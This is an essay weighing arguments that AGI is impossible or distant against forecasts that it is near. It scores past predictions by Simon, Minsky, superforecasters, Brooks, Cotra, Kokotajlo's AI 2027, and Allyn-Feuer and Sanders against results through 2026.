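Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith are among the few who argue that AGI is flatly impossible. Their argument is about models instead of computing time:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human body in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can describe complex systems only partly and for limited purposes.
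4. No computer can therefore reproduce human intelligence.

The third step relies on the idea of an ergodic process, in which the average for one case over a long enough time equals the average across many cases at one moment. Landgrebe and Smith give an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler repeatedly tosses a coin. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5, and tails by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so her expected gain is 5% per toss. But one head and one tail together multiply her money by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% per toss. After 100 tosses, gamblers who started with $100 would have about $13,000 on average, because a few would win enormous sums, while the typical gambler would have about 50 cents.

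An AI that learns from past data relies on the future resembling the past. Landgrebe and Smith argue that if human life is not ergodic, no amount of past data is an adequate sample of what people will face next. A system can therefore do well in training and still fail in the real world.

The coin game does not show this. It is not ergodic, yet anyone who knows the rules can calculate both averages exactly, so a lack of ergodicity cannot by itself make a process impossible to model. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the game is simpler than real complex systems, but their argument then also needs the claim that nobody will ever find adequate models of those systems.

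William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university in Buffalo, challenges that claim in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), a response to the book in which the two first made their case. He argues that they show at most that present mathematics cannot model the brain perfectly, and do not prove that no other kind of mathematics could. He also notes that a textbook they cite on complex systems describes such systems as "algorithmic", which is close to the opposite of their view.

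His other, stronger objection is that Landgrebe and Smith assume engineers would have to copy the human mind in detail, when AGI only needs to achieve similar results. People cannot predict a complex world exactly either, but they manage with rough models and frequent corrections. For example, a self-driving car can be useful without a mathematical guarantee of safety, as long as it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

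In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith answer two arguments from AI's supporters. The first is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function. They reply, correctly, that this theorem guarantees that such a network exists, not that training will find it. The second is that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. They reply that a simulation would need the exact state of about 10^26 interacting particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good argument against copying a particular brain particle by particle, but it has little force against LLMs, because their makers never tried to do that.

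Landgrebe and Smith also dismiss the high scores of recent models, and some of their evidence is sound. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59% of them. Several models could also reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On a new test with private code, leading models at first scored about 23%, against over 70% on the old one, although the new problems were also harder.

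Memorisation cannot explain the proofs AI produced in 2026. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so the training data could not have contained a proof of it. Landgrebe and Smith published their essay six weeks before that proof, but after OpenAI refuted Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in May. Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that mathematics is a closed system with fixed rules, unlike a conversation or a war. They would then be claiming only that AI's success in fields where computers can check the answers may not carry over to other fields, which is a more modest claim than that human-level AI is impossible.

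### The case against imminent AGI

Most sceptics in late 2026 make weaker claims than these. In November the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and four co-authors argued in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (Hattiangadi, Dubhashi et al., 2026) that there is no good reason to expect AGI soon. They were responding to warnings that AGI might destroy humanity within a few years. They think the race to build it is a greater danger, because data centres will use a lot of energy from fossil fuels.

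Their target is a paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It predicts that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028 and that superhuman AI will quickly follow. Hattiangadi and colleagues make three objections to this reasoning:

- **Bottlenecks.** Progress in AI depends on many things, including the design of models, hardware, data and training environments. A delay in any of them could hold up the rest, and AGI might also need a discovery in cognitive science that nobody has made.
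- **No roadmap.** Nobody can say exactly how to build AGI. If anyone knew, they would already have done it.
- **No reason to expect AI to find the way.** Writing and debugging programs is not enough. If people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, they have little reason to think that their machines will.

The point about bottlenecks is sound. The shortage of compute at OpenAI, for example, is a reason to doubt the date of 2028.

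The lack of a roadmap is weaker evidence. Engineers built today's LLMs without a precise plan for most of the models' abilities, and often discovered new ones only after training a larger model. Even when engineers know how to build something, the remaining steps can take time and money.

The third objection became less convincing when the Riemann hypothesis was proved, sixteen days after the article appeared. Proving a theorem is different from designing an AGI, but people's failure to solve a problem clearly doesn't mean their machines will fail too. AI is also probably speeding up AI research already.

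Hattiangadi and colleagues go furthest when they conclude that the expectation of AGI soon is "baseless" and that any rational estimate of the danger must be tiny. Their own arguments don't support this. If nobody knows which bottlenecks matter or how many discoveries remain, AGI could take much longer than Chan and colleagues predict, but it is also hard to rule out an early arrival.

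## Whose forecasts have held up?

In November, two months after Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", Hattiangadi and colleagues said there was no basis for expecting AGI soon. Both sides have been making predictions for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed. A forecaster can be good at predicting an AI's test scores but bad at predicting its effects on technology and the economy, or the reverse.

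### The forecasts of the 1960s

Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky expected researchers to substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

Simon's deadline for machines that could do all human work passed in 1985, when DARPA's researchers were still struggling to make computers see. Machines still couldn't do all human work in 2026, so he was wrong by at least 41 years. The generation Minsky allowed was over by the end of the 1990s, when machine intelligence was out of favour with funders.

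These are the promoters' clearest failed forecasts, and Simon and Minsky were two of the people who knew most about AI. Their failures are a good reason to distrust any expert who gives a confident date. They are weaker evidence against today's forecasts, because forecasters now have years of measurements, while Simon and Minsky had only a few early programs.

### The superforecasters' miss

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 people estimated the chances of events related to threats to humanity, including advances in AI. Some were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the rest were experts in the subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four concerned AI tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the result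 AI achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many school and university subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The experts thought each result two to four times as likely as the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the four results were independent, but rapid progress in LLMs drove all four, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

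Across all the resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, but the superforecasters came closer. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Doubting that a new technology will arrive on time is often a good habit, but it led the superforecasters to underestimate progress in AI.

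### Predicting a year ahead

Forecasters did much better over a single year. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand by the end of 2025. Most of them worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

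| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
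| Americans who named computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Among the tests, forecasters underestimated Cybench scores the most, partly because many of them ignored the existing trend and went by how hard the test looked. They overestimated scores only on SWE-bench, where flawed problems that OpenAI later found may have held results down.

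The survey also shows that test scores are a poor guide to when AGI will arrive. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the scores about as accurately as those who expected such machines later. Two forecasters can agree that a model will score 80% on a programming test and still disagree about whether it is close to replacing programmers.

Even a good forecaster can fall behind quickly, as Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did in 2026. On 14 January, when the best model on METR's software tasks had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate, she predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In early March, about seven weeks after making her forecast, Cotra abandoned it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and said she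 now expected more than 100 hours.

The measured horizon was still below 24 hours, and METR's uncertainty range was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because its tests contained few tasks that long. But Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still struggle with 24-hour tasks after ten more months of rapid progress. The later doubling times of 3.6 months and 129 days support her view. Starting from 12 hours in February, they imply a horizon of roughly 60 to 80 hours by early December, well above her January forecast and somewhat below her March one.

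### Forecasts of AI's effects

Revenue was the biggest surprise in the 2025 survey. Even people who expected human-level AI within a few years predicted only about half of what the three companies would earn. Part of the reason was that OpenAI's share of the starting figure was out of date, from August 2024. But even with newer figures, the revenue rate grew almost fivefold in a year, while many forecasters assumed it would double or triple. Cotra reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had made the same mistakes in her own 2025 forecasts, somewhat overestimating test scores and greatly underestimating revenue.

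AI's sales have exceeded forecasts, which counts against a popular sceptical view that AI keeps getting better at tests without becoming more useful. Customers evidently found it useful enough to pay for. But revenue does not measure how much more they produce as a result. Productivity statistics have not shown a large gain, and Naam found that agents' reliable time horizons at work were far shorter than test scores suggested. So forecasters who underestimated AI's sales did not necessarily underestimate its effect on other technologies.

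Deployment in the physical world has disappointed promoters more. In his annual review of his own predictions, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) lists twenty forecasts about self-driving cars, all collected in 2017 and most made by senior executives. The deadlines for eighteen have passed, and by his reckoning none has come true, even late.

### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built and sold thousands of factory robots, has been sceptical of AI hype for years. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates for cars, robots, AI and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year.

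| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's verdict by January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A widely accepted "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 | LLMs, in 2023 |
| Driverless taxis that go anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo's service in San Francisco looks like this, but people help the cars remotely |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | 2027 | Still below 10% for 2025 |
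| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None |
| A laboratory robot that can carry a parcel from a van into a house | 2025 | None |
| A laboratory chatbot that keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | 2023 | Avoids repetition but lacks lasting memory |

Brooks concludes that his predictions held up well and that he was "a little too optimistic" overall. That conclusion is hard to assess because he predicted that things would happen "no earlier than" a given year. If something predicted for no earlier than 2025 still hasn't happened in 2026, the prediction was right, so the missing robots he counts as errors weren't errors. But such predictions are also easy to get right, since a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2040" beside every new technology would be right for years without knowing much about any of them.

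He judges some of his other forecasts more generously. He counts LLMs as the next big thing beyond deep learning, but they hardly qualify because they are a product of it. Waymo's taxis arrived about eight years earlier than he thought possible. He objects that a truly driverless car would not need remote help, and a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 supports his objection. Waymo's cars requested human confirmation at dark traffic lights, and so many requests came in at once that answers were slow and stationary cars blocked junctions. Still, a passenger can order a taxi with nobody at the wheel, which is most of what people expected in 2018.

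Brooks's less formal warnings have done worse. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes his view that the novelty of LLMs would wear off as people tried to build real systems with them. A year later, he warned readers that another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest, might be close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). AI investment has since grown enormously.

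Brooks (2026) offers a good explanation for the mixed record in the post *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, which argues that people make bad predictions when they confuse the speeds of research, hype and deployment. A new research idea can take decades to work and then improve every few months. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, typically takes twenty years or more to spread widely. The operating system Linux, for example, appeared in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Brooks's predictions have been best for robots and other machines that someone has to build and make safe, and worst for LLMs, which people could use through a website within days of their release.

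### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has one of the best-known forecasting records among people who expect AGI soon. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote a scenario of how AI might develop up to 2026, including the rise of chatbots. Williams, himself a sceptic, says that the scenario has held up "surprisingly well" and that people like Kokotajlo have generally been more accurate about AI's capabilities than their critics.

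A single successful scenario is hard to weigh as evidence. It contains many claims of different importance, so its score depends on which ones a reader counts. Many people also wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and people remember those who turned out to be right.

His second scenario is easier to score because it contains more numbers. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, described AI automating its own research and reaching superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, two of them scored the scenario's first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Overall, the measures they tracked had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July, with more data, they raised that estimate to about 75%.

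AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario expected. The forecasters graded their own work, but they published the underlying figures, so readers can check them. Many people considered the scenario wild, but in its first year it was too fast by perhaps a third, a much smaller error than the superforecasters made about the Olympiad.

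### Multiplying ten probabilities

The most detailed sceptical forecast is Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI and had won about $4,200 in the 2022 tournament, and both authors believed AGI was possible. They entered the essay in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including manual work, at human cost or less. They listed ten things that must happen for it to arrive by 2043 and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

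| Requirement | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The necessary algorithms | 60% | In dispute |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | Partly met where computers can check answers |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for one person's work | 16% | Partly met for tasks that AI can already do |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | Not met |
| A huge expansion of chips and power | 46% | Under way, but demand exceeds supply |
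| No derailment by regulation | 70% | Met so far |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | Met so far |
| No derailment by war | 70% | Met so far |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | Met so far |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% | Met so far |

Multiplying these gives 0.4%. The arithmetic is correct, but the method is very sensitive to how closely the steps are linked. Suppose each of ten steps has a 70% chance of success on its own. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7^10, or about 3%. If success at the first step raises the chance of each of the others to 95%, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.7 × 0.95^9, or about 44%.

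Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection and say they allowed for the links, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster. They also point out that some links work against AGI, since governments might regulate it or go to war over it. These are fair points, but their allowance may still be too small, because an AGI that had passed the first two steps would be a capable engineer and could help to design robots and cut its own running costs. If the chance of failure at each of the ten steps were halved, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the combined probability would rise 30-fold to about 12%.

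The running-cost estimate has held up worst. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that a human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second, and guessed that AGI would probably need a rate within a factor of 10,000 of that. Davidson and Houlden's estimate for the brain was 10^15, at least 100,000 times lower. Nobody knows the right figure, but current models do hours of skilled programming with far less computing power than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They also thought hardware would become at most about 100 times as cost-efficient in 15 years. At the recent rate of 49% a year, it would become about 400 times as cost-efficient, although physical limits may slow this improvement.

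The forecast is less relevant to digital technology because its definition of transformative AGI is so demanding. An AGI could design software and chips without robots, and the first three requirements alone have a combined probability of about 4%. The definition also excludes AI that is cheap but uneven, which fairly describes the systems now finding security holes and proving theorems. Transformative AGI may well not arrive by 2043, but AI could still have transformed digital technology by then.

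### Extrapolating trends

Many forecasts of AGI extend a trend into the future. *Making AI Inevitable*, by the political scientists Mark Fisher and John Severini, argues that such forecasts depend more on a view of history than on technical knowledge. They cite the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal output kept doubling. He extended the pattern to technology and then to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

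Ray Kurzweil knew that a single technology follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but he argued that a new technology always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Fisher and Severini object that past data cannot guarantee that another technology will take over. People can agree on every fact about today's AI and still disagree about whether the next S-curve will begin on time.

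This is a strong objection to forecasts that look decades ahead, but extrapolation has worked well over a few years. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. In the 2025 survey, people who ignored the trend on Cybench would have done better to follow it. A steady trend is therefore decent evidence about AI's test scores next year, but poor evidence about the economy of 2050.

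### The move towards 2027

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has changed its forecasts repeatedly.

| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman AI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| Early 2026 | Full automation of coding in 2029 (Kokotajlo) or the early 2030s (Eli Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
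| August 2026 | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April figure comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August one from Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November change was much more abrupt. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) defines a superhuman AI researcher as AI so good that a company would rather have it without any human researchers than have the world's best researchers without any AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given such an AI only even odds of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all office work before 2028.

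METR's study of Anthropic was their main reason. They took it to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then projected the recent pace forward in several ways, most of which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028.

The group overestimated AI progress in 2025 and then underestimated it in 2026, so its errors have not consistently run in one direction. But the swings show how much one piece of evidence, even one as uncertain as METR's estimate, can move its forecast date. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, so nobody will be able to score it if companies or governments impose one.

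### Why do forecasters still disagree?

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field by the research organisation RAND, finds that forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different things. One survey of AI researchers gave 2047 as the median date for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap reflects the time needed to put AI to use. Rewording a question can also move estimates by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

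RAND adds that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, often reach very different conclusions. It identifies three underlying disputes: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly AI's abilities will grow once it helps with research, and how quickly the economy will adopt it. Past accuracy can't yet settle these disputes because few forecasts of AGI itself have come due. In the 2022 tournament, participants' skill at short-term questions had no clear connection with their views on long-term dangers.

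On the first dispute, 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that many AI researchers doubted the companies' main strategy, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it gives no date. "Current approaches" is also vague. If an LLM with a new kind of long-term memory became the first AGI, the 76% could say that it needed a new idea, and the companies could say that scaling had worked.

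More forecasts can be checked in 2030. One question in the 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Other questions will test predictions about AI's economic effects, including how many people in rich countries have or want jobs and how much software and information services contribute to the US economy.
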